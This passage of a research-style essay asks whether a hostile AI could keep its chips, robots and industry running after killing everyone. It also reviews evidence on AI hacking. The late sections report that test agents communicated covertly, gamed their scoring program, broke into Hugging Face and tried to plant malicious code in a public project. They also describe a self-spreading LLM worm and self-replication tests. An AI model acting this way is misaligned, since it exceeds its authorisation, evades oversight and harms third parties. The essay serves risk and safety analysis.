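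Meta's later figures give a similar range. Salpekar and colleagues listed 678 interruptions, of which 214 came from memory faults, faulty computation and other problems on the GPU itself. They reported 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At the usual eight GPUs per server, about 3% of GPUs would fail each year if every GPU fault were permanent. They also estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, which would put the rate at about 9% if GPUs caused the same share of failures. Neither estimate is based on a direct count of dead chips.

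Failure rates for whole machines can be much higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many failures required repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those rates would disable between 22% and 46% of the hardware in a year. A failed server may still contain several good GPUs, but using them would require a robot that could open the server, find the fault and move the parts.

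Software already deals with most failures by restarting jobs and moving them away from bad machines, but it does not repair the machines. During Meta's 54 days, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of data from the Delta supercomputer to estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. Without technicians to repair failed machines, this spare capacity would run down.

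Some faults are also hard to notice. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that had produced wrong numbers, often without any other sign of trouble. Finding the faulty machine took several hours to several days. An AI running on old chips would have to find such errors in its own hardware, perhaps while they were affecting its reasoning.

### Microsoft's sealed data centre

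Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a test of hardware without people. In 2018 the company lowered a steel tube of servers 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and used the cold sea to cool the servers. Nobody could reach the servers to repair them, so the team left failed ones switched off. It raised the tube after about two years and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate it saw on land.

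Six of the 855 servers in Microsoft's underwater data center failed, compared with eight of the 135 in a parallel experiment on land, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. (Microsoft itself says there were 864 servers under water.) The test lasted 25 months and eight days, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers*, so about 0.3% of the servers under water and 2.8% of those on land failed each year. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen around the underwater servers and the absence of people who might bump into them explained most of the difference.

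This is good evidence that computers can run for two years with nobody in the room, but much weaker evidence about an AI data centre after human extinction. The servers ran much cooler than racks of modern AI chips, and their electricity came from a grid that people maintained on shore. Two years is also too short to show which parts wear out after ten. Still, sealing a room and filling it with nitrogen is far easier than making a chip, and an AI could probably do it with fairly simple robots.

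These records make it plausible that 1% to 10% of GPUs would fail each year, though the lower end would require gentle use and good cooling. If we read AI Impacts' range as an average lifespan and assume a constant failure rate, it implies an annual loss of 13% to 18%, which looks too pessimistic. Byrnes's estimate of "decades" could be right for a large share of chips, but nobody has observed a fleet of modern GPUs for that long.

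### Living on salvaged chips

*Scavenging* means surviving on the chips, solar panels and machines that people leave behind. How long an AI could run this way depends first on power. A home solar array rated at 5 kilowatts produces that much only in strong sun, and might average 0.75 kilowatts once nights, clouds and winter are included. One H100, a common data-centre GPU, draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load. So one array could power about one H100, not counting the power needed for the rest of the computer, cooling, storage losses or charging a robot.

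The solar panels should last about as long as Byrnes's figure of 30 years. Makers usually design them to last 25 to 30 years, and old panels tend to lose output gradually rather than stop working. The electronics that convert their output often fail sooner. Car batteries, which Byrnes suggested for storage, usually last only a few years and wear out faster if they are drained every night. An AI could avoid much of this battery wear by computing only in daylight, but it would lose more than half its working hours.

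Suppose the AI collects a million data-centre GPUs and runs them all. The table shows how many would remain if a constant share failed each year.

| Annual loss | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 904,000 | 818,000 | 605,000 |
| 3% | 737,000 | 544,000 | 218,000 |
| 9% | 389,000 | 152,000 | 9,000 |

Even in the worst row, about 150,000 chips remain after 20 years, so a chip shortage would not stop the AI within months, contrary to what the critic first expected. But assuming a constant failure rate may be too optimistic. If some component reliably wears out after 25 years, most of the chips could fail within a short period, with little warning in the first decade.

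An AI could make its hardware last longer by storing spare chips instead of running them all at once. Suppose it has a million chips, runs the 50,000 it needs, and keeps the rest in cool, dry storage to replace those that fail. If 9% of the running chips and 1% of the stored ones fail each year, the reserve lasts about 113 years. If it ran all million from the start, fewer than 50,000 would still work after 32 years. Fifty thousand chips need about 35 megawatts, plus power for cooling and the rest of the servers. A single medium-sized dam could supply all of this. However, the 1% failure rate for stored chips is a guess, and solder and capacitors age even when unused.

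The number of AIs those chips could run depends on how much computing each AI needs. If one chip is enough for an AI of human ability, as Byrnes assumes, 50,000 chips could run 50,000 AIs, roughly the population of a small town. If each AI needs 1,000 chips, they could run 50, and if each needs 10,000, only five. Models spread over many chips are also more fragile, because one failure can interrupt all the chips. Better software reduces this problem. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that ordinary training on about 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time on useful work. They raised this to 80% by letting healthy groups of GPUs continue while a damaged group restarted.

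The calculation also assumes that robots can enter the data centres, pull out heavy servers without damaging them, carry them to a source of power, and then test, clean and rewire them for decades. If robots can't do this, the number of surviving chips hardly matters. The two robots in Byrnes's thought experiment would have to build many more working robots before there were enough to look after 50,000 GPUs, let alone a million.

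### Making new chips

Making new chips is the hardest step because it requires so many specialised skills and products. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, gases and light-sensitive chemicals. Its machines build a modern processor through hundreds of operations, which include depositing thin films, printing patterns on them, etching away some of the material and altering the electrical properties of what remains. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, and it relies on suppliers of lasers and nearly perfect mirrors. The finished processor also needs fast memory chips beside it and a package that connects them.

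Byrnes proposed to avoid these machines by drawing the patterns with electron beams. The idea is technically sound as far as it goes, and chip makers already use electron beams to draw the masters from which they print. The difficulty is speed. A beam has to deliver a certain electric charge to every part of the pattern, so

writing time = charge needed per unit of area × area written ÷ beam current.

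An electron beam would take about 41 days to expose half the surface of a standard 300-millimetre wafer for one layer. This assumes a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes, which are reasonable values for fine work. An extreme-ultraviolet machine exposes more than 150 wafers an hour, which is roughly 150,000 times faster. A stronger current would speed up the electron beam but also blur it, because electrons repel one another. Machines with many separate beams are much faster but much harder to build.

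An AI that only replaced its failed chips could manage with a tiny fraction of the world's present chip output, so it may not need the millions of electron-beam machines Byrnes describes. In the rationing example, 4,500 working chips fail each year. A machine takes 11 hours to write one layer of a large GPU, which has an area of about 8 square centimetres. With 60 layers per GPU, each machine completes about 13 a year, so some 350 machines could replace the losses if every processor worked. If nine out of ten were defective, the AI would need about 3,500. Making the memory chips as well would raise the number of machines several times over, so this would still be a big industrial project.

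Slow writing therefore probably wouldn't defeat Byrnes's proposal, but the rest of the process might. The beam has to hold its position to within a few nanometres for hours, and each layer has to line up with the one below. Purifying silicon, etching it and depositing films all require other equipment, which also wears out. A simpler process might exist, as he argues, but nobody has made a modern GPU this way.

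The AI could also use cruder chips. A chip with features ten times as wide fits about a hundredth as many transistors in the same area, so the AI would need about a hundred such chips to match the transistor count of one modern GPU. They would also run more slowly and use far more energy. Crude chips could control robots and factory equipment, which would free the modern ones to run the AI. Whether crude chips could ever run the AI itself depends on how much computing it needs.

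### The missing workforce

Even an AI with an intact chip factory might not be able to run it. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained. He thought it quite possible that people would need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know is *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that nobody has written down. Lee's example was a technician in Taiwan who knows that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem. Thousands of people there have similar knowledge.

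Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese technician's job would be profitable. Cotra added that future AIs may learn new work very quickly. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve through trial and error.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how strong the profit motive to automate the remaining factory work would be. Lee thought factories had probably automated most routine tasks already and still needed people when a machine broke down. He saw no huge profit in replacing those people if it saved only their wages and didn't make the factory run much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Collier added that a lack of trained people hampers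 attempts to make chips in the United States. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but suspected they were difficult to build because they required expertise that is hard to write down.

Cotra's reply about training is plausible, but it works only if industry has automated the technicians' work while they are still alive to demonstrate it, and the dependence argument is that this must happen. An AI that attacks first and rebuilds later would have to learn the work by itself.

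Such an AI would have some advantages over Lee's survivors. It could copy the factories' computer records before the attack, and copies of the AI could share what they learned. But Lee's survivors would still have electricity, spare parts and suppliers of everything except chips. The AI would have to restart factories that had lost power without warning, with chemicals left in the pipes, and revive their suppliers too.

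Trial and error in a chip factory is also slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A wafer usually takes two or three months to pass through a modern factory. An AI could test many single steps in parallel and find some faults early, but other faults appear only in a finished chip. Twenty rounds of correction, done one after another, would take three to five years. An AI with a century's supply of stored chips could wait that long. If the whole restart took 30 years, in line with Lee's "decades", an AI that ran all of its million chips from the start would have about 400,000 left at a 3% annual loss and 59,000 at 9%.

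## How much work machines would have to take over

To restart a chip factory, an AI would also need suppliers of gases, pumps, steel and electricity, and those suppliers would need suppliers of their own. Economists have a standard method for tracing such chains, and applying it to an economy of machines suggests that the machines could be self-sufficient by taking over only a limited part of the work people do today, but they would have to do nearly every kind of job within that part.

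### An economy without consumers

Input-output tables show what each industry buys from every other. One column lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another lists the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and about 400 industries.

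Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used these tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Everything an industry produces has one of a few uses. Other industries use it up as material, or it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment, or people consume it. Binder sets consumption to zero and reinvests whatever remains. If *x* lists the output of every sector, then

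*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*,

where *A* gives the materials that each sector uses up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, *K* the equipment that the sector must own, and *g* the growth rate. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest *g* that such an economy can sustain, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

A made-up economy with one product shows why *g* can be large. Suppose $100 of equipment makes $120 of goods a year, and the economy uses $50 of that for materials and $10 for replacements. The other $60 becomes new equipment, so the economy grows by 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months if it reinvests continuously. Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories would have no workers.

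To replace the workers, Binder adds two sectors to the tables, one that makes robot bodies and one that sells computing from data centres. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and industries with manual workers must also own robots. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. For computing, he uses a middle estimate of how much is needed to match a human brain, which implies that a server with eight GPUs replaces about 130 workers. This is more generous than Byrnes's assumption of one chip for each AI of human ability.

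The results don't depend much on these prices. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy's doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. But the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so a factor of ten covers only some of the uncertainty. An economy that had to devote most of its output to chips would be quite different.

The mix of industries changes a great deal.

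| Sector | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing industries in the table make up about 10% of American output today and 62% of the machine economy's. Consumer goods and most services nearly vanish, including the nursing, teaching and childcare that people often bring up when they doubt that AI can replace human labour. (Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would shift too.)

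This mix is for growing as fast as possible. An AI that only maintained its existing machines would need much less construction, but it would still need most of the industries on the list, because even a small chip industry uses steel, chemicals and electricity. A smaller AI population reduces the amount of work much more than it reduces the number of different jobs.

### The tasks that need a body

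The series then breaks this machine economy's jobs into tasks, using O*NET, an American database of what people in each occupation do. More than half of the work needs no body, either because it serves no purpose once the workers are gone or because someone could do it remotely, as with most of a plant's record-keeping and coordination. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes and trucks, and 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33% requires moving around and using hands.

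Half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange the building and the flow of parts to suit a robot. Another 32% is outdoors, in less predictable conditions. The last 18%, or about 6% of all the work in the machine economy, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder considers this the hardest work to automate, because each breakdown is different and the broken part is often in a cramped space.

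These percentages depend on judgement. Binder sorted the tasks into categories himself, didn't grade the construction jobs one by one, and judged what robot bodies can do partly from company videos. The percentages also describe the United States, whereas the AI production stack crosses many countries. Still, his work is a useful start on the map Cotra had asked for, showing which jobs in the stack people do and which robots do.

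Binder guesses that if engineers had to automate everything now, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks. The hardest tasks are those done by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a flange, and those involving floppy materials. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, for example, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car. Robots contain wiring too, so making more robots may include a task that machines can't do.

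### Closure

Engineers who designed self-copying factories for the Moon ran into the same problem of small remainders. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that a 1979 NASA workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would need 6,000 years. A factory that first copied itself, and whose copies did the same, would need less than 20 years. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea, and in the summer of 1980 four members of a larger NASA study broke away to work on designs.

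*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the study's report, describes one factory design with four main parts. The first mines and refines raw materials, the second turns them into components, and the third makes useful products. The fourth, called a universal constructor, assembles the components into another complete factory. To show that such a design was credible, the team had to estimate its *closure*, the share of the parts, materials and work it needed that it could supply itself.

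Freitas (1981) examined whether a 100-ton "seed" factory could produce enough of each material to grow, which is called quantitative closure. Qualitative closure means that a factory can make every kind of thing it contains, so a factory that produced plenty of steel but no bearings would lack it. The team noted that proving closure for parts would require listing every screw, washer and spring in the factory. NASA's next leadership didn't fund the project, so nobody built the factory to test the design.

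How much closure a system needs depends on what is already available around it. The NASA team imagined a row of finished robots that each lack only a fuse. One working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then starts working. The robot has in a sense reproduced, but almost all the difficult work was done beforehand. A lunar factory that starts with bare soil has a far harder job. Byrnes's two robots would start out much closer to the fuse robot's situation, but as their salvage ran out they would have to do more and more of what the lunar factory does.

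Even with nearly complete closure, factories can copy themselves only until their supply of outside parts runs out. Suppose a 100-ton factory copies itself once a year and can make 97% of its parts by weight. The other 3 tons, perhaps chips and bearings, come from a warehouse that holds 300 tons, enough for 100 new factories. If each new factory also copies itself every year, the stock runs out during the seventh year. Making the warehouse ten times as large, or reducing the share of outside parts to 0.3%, would add only about three years. Once the warehouse is empty, nobody can build another factory, and the existing ones stop as their chips and bearings wear out.

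If the first factory made no copies and only replaced a tenth of its parts each year, it would take 0.3 tons a year from the warehouse. The stock would last a thousand years if the parts didn't spoil. Incomplete closure is therefore a much more urgent problem for an AI that expands than for one that stays small. Replacing humanity involves expansion, so it eventually requires closure of very nearly 100%.

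A shortage of labour can be worse than a shortage of parts, because an AI can store spare gearboxes but can't store a technician's future repairs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter account of his argument, regards tasks that resist automation as a limited obstacle. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

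This is right as long as the people are alive. If they all died, the 5% of work that machines could not do, which had not prevented an enormous boom, would bring industry to a stop once the stocks ran out. In Cotra's terms, *h* would still be 100%, even though machines did 95% of the work.

Input-output tables don't show such gaps. They measure goods in dollars, so within the semiconductor sector a dollar of the simplest chips counts the same as a dollar of the most advanced processors. Binder's model also treats the economy as closed to trade, as if American-style industries could make whatever the United States now imports. I think his calculation is fairly good evidence that an automated industry could produce enough steel, power and machinery to reproduce itself, but much weaker evidence that it would have everything essential.

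### How fast an automated economy could grow

The speed of automation affects how long a hostile AI would have to wait, and how long people would have to notice and respond. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots.
3. Nanotechnology takes over.

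Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They assume that AI instructions make workers twice as productive, that better management makes firms three times as productive, and that former office workers double the manual workforce. Each factor is a rough guess, and workers might not cooperate.

For the second stage, they use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double. The first starts from American manufacturers, who own physical capital worth about twice their annual output, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to one year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which could pay for itself in five months. But doubling so quickly would mean building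 new factories within weeks, at much greater expense, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI labour for planning and design would be cheap.

The paper is presented as a rough research note, and its conclusions vary a little. The main text suggests a doubling time on the order of a year, but the end of the appendix suggests a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The paper predicts that the process will speed up as robots become cheaper to make, until doublings take days or weeks. Its evidence for that limit is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that such speeds are physically possible, but it is little evidence of whether factories could reach them.

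Binder's estimates for the second stage are similar, and it is clearer which assumptions matter.

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, present operating hours | 1.2 years |
| The same methods, with factories running day and night | About 11 months |
| Day and night, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| As above, with people consuming a large share of the output | 2.2 years |
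| New choice of production methods to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last row assumes no new inventions. Factories now include offices and other facilities that only people need, and firms buy equipment that lasts for decades, which makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Older methods might also become useful again. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel, so it could be the better design if robots were cheap. Binder calculates that the highest growth rate American methods allow has more than halved since 1947. He is less certain how far these savings would go, since some of the estimates extrapolate well beyond anything firms have tried.

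Today's economy couldn't start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects machinery and metals to double within months, but electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Construction delays and ordinary levels of saving could stretch the first doubling to about five years. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

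These estimates all begin after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which Binder defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. They also assume that people help at first, by running the existing mines and factories while automated ones are built and by doing the jobs that robots still can't. An AI that killed everyone would start with salvage and a few robots instead of a working economy of several billion people, so the estimate of four or five years doesn't apply to how long it would need to rebuild industry.

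Four or five years of rapid growth, however, isn't very long for an AI to wait, and in the earlier example a five-year wait was still much better than an immediate attack. But someone also has to decide to build all this. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair. Binder argues that competition between countries would make the build-out hard to prevent, but this is a political argument, and his tables provide no evidence for or against it.

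### How many robots there are

Robot production is far below what these models require. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates robot output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
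| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is hard to interpret. It is much easier to increase production from a few hundred to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. If the trend continued, production would reach a million a year in about three years. That would take about six years if output doubled every year, and about 18 if it doubled every three years, which is roughly the average doubling time across all five types. If humanoids become useful, doubling every year seems the most reasonable of the three assumptions, because it is close to the trend for four-legged robots, which customers already buy for inspection and security.

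The nearest obstacle to reaching a million humanoids is the supply of *reducers*, a kind of gearbox. Motors spin fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a reducer to trade speed for force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses two common types, with six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. Hands with many more joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

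This limit could rise fairly quickly. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres. Denain and Rivière think output could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. In that case, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Factory construction would still cause delays. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China, even with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also require some 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers if people run the production lines, as the forecast assumes. The forecast leaves out the possibility that robots could help build robots, which would speed up production later.

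It isn't clear how many robots would be enough. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 20 million, and a third of their work needs a body with hands, as in Binder's breakdown, robots would have to do the manual work of about 6.7 million people. If each robot does the work of four people, that takes 1.7 million robots. If each replaces only one person, because robots are slow or have to stand idle at remote mines, it takes 6.7 million. With a working life of five years, between 330,000 and 1.3 million new robots would be needed each year just to maintain the fleet. The inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, production would need to be on the scale of a million humanoids a year, and there could be enough robots well before they are skilled enough to do the work.

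### Hands, and robots that keep working

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it. Human hands have about 17,000 touch sensors, and current training methods don't try to reproduce the sense of touch. Cotra and Lee both take this debate seriously, but Lee suspects that bodies might depend on technology we don't have. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch, and no manufactured finger heals after a cut. Cotra asks whether engineers don't know how to build a good hand or have had no profitable reason to. If someone could build one for, say, $100 million, mass production might bring the price down.

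One way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or its AI is to let a person control it. If it still fails, better AI probably won't help much. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have built underwater structures with remotely operated machines. More recently, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset used 1X's NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy, and such demonstrations rarely include heavy or forceful work. But they suggest that present robot bodies could do many light jobs with better control.

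Binder points out that amputees farm and do many other kinds of manual work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers operated by a cable. This is good evidence that much manual work doesn't require a human hand, though these workers still have human judgement and usually one good hand. Lee partly agrees, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. He and Binder therefore disagree mainly about the last few percent of tasks.

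Robot control is improving quickly. In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, published a set of manipulation challenges that he thought were beyond existing systems. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them. Its robots used ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which favours Cotra's view that poor control explains much of the robots' weakness. Holson has since set harder challenges, which were still unsolved when Binder discussed them in 2026.

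However, a successful demonstration doesn't show that a robot can do the job all year. Lee recalled that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Robots also wear out. Lee imagined one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down. If another robot could fix it in eight hours, repairs would take up only about 5% of the fleet's working time, which an AI could easily tolerate.

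Spare parts would be a bigger problem. If each robot in a fleet of two million wore out one reducer a week, the fleet would use about 100 million a year. The world makes about 17 million precision reducers a year, counting all the main types. If each robot wore out only one a year, the fleet would need two million. An AI that had to make its own reducers might therefore gain more from longer-lasting joints than from better fingers.

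## What tests and incidents show about AI hacking

An AI that lacks chips, robots and gearboxes might try to take over the ones people already have. In Byrnes's scenario it starts by hacking into nearly every computer in the world. For such an attack to work, the AI has to enter computer systems, spread copies of itself, get the money and computing power to run them, keep its access while defenders try to remove it, and turn control of computers into control of machinery. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better for some of these steps than for others.

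### Entering systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

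Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so luck could explain some of the improvement. The longer trend is more informative. In February 2026, AISI estimated from a set of shorter hacking tasks that the length of tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend predicted.

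The simulated network was an easy target because the models started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

Real networks provide some evidence too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system called ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. It also mentions an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which the company's Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six critical decisions. An AI acting alone would have to make those decisions as well.

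Hacking skill also depends on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying a model's computing budget by a given factor raised its performance by about the same amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. An AI that lost most of its data centres would therefore probably become a worse hacker.

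### Spreading copies

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, so people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. Guan and colleagues built a prototype worm that uses a language model to examine each machine and work out how to attack it. They released it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs without human help, it took full control of an average of 23 machines and started working copies of itself on about 20. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

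Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures were due to faulty code written by the model. But when one copy failed, another could try. If the attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 90% of the time. Real attempts on a difficult machine are not independent, which may be why the worm usually failed to take over about ten machines during the whole week.

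The researchers also gave the worm public information about several weaknesses discovered after its model was trained, and it took control of the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations often take weeks or months to repair a known weakness, so a worm that can exploit one within days would find many machines still vulnerable.

Several features of the experiment made it easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one weakness, every machine could reach every other, and none had security software. The researchers also wrote tools to help the worm install its copies, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this on its own. Guan and colleagues have withheld parts of the design for safety while they wait for peer review, so other researchers can't yet check everything.

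### Finding computing power and money

Most office computers can't run a capable language model, and only five machines in the test network counted as having GPUs. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere.

In the main runs, the researchers supplied the worm's computing power from a shared pool of GPUs. A separate experiment tested whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. In 22 of 32 attempts, it set up its own language model on a captured machine with a GPU and started a new copy of itself there. Anyone can download the model, so no company could have stopped the worm by cutting off its access.

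This is good evidence that a small model can keep itself running on stolen hardware, but the most capable models are much larger. The worm's model fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs hundreds of closely connected chips couldn't run on office computers scattered around the world. It would have to occupy part of a large data centre, whose owner would probably notice having less capacity to sell. If an AI of human ability eventually fits on one chip, as Byrnes assumes, far more of the world's hardware will be worth stealing.

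An AI with enough money could rent computing power instead. In 2025, AISI researchers published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself without permission. Models from early 2025 could rent cloud computers and copy model files out of weakly protected systems. But they struggled to pass the identity checks that some sellers require and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a lot since then, so these failures are poor evidence about what the best models can do now.

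Neither RepliBench nor the worm experiment shows whether an AI could steal money on the scale that Byrnes imagines. This gap may not matter much, because a worm that runs on other people's computers has few expenses.

### Keeping access: two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents twice attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In both cases the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that companies use in their public products.

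The larger incident began with a test at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work. This led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they weren't trying to seize power or survive.

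The smaller incident happened at AISI, which had given agents a simulated network to attack and had deliberately let them access the internet. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had tested in 43 runs in total.

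| | Attack on Hugging Face | AISI's test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–13 July | 25–28 July |
| Scale | About 700 agents | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs |
| Outcome | Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code collections | Agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer or employee reviewing it refused; AISI found no real-world harm |
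| Discovery | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion that week; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | Security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July |
| End | Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July; OpenAI began shutting the agents out on 20 July | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

The Hugging Face attack shows how long agents can continue after the first alert. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the test and let the test continue. The agents' activity then crashed an internal system, and a second alert on 5 July led the company to take that system offline. It resumed the tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate and had reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several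 warning signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI still didn't know about the attack when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found they were investigating the same stolen login credentials. In the meantime, agents running on a different OpenAI model had used material that the first group left behind to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The company locked down the family of models on 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down six days later.

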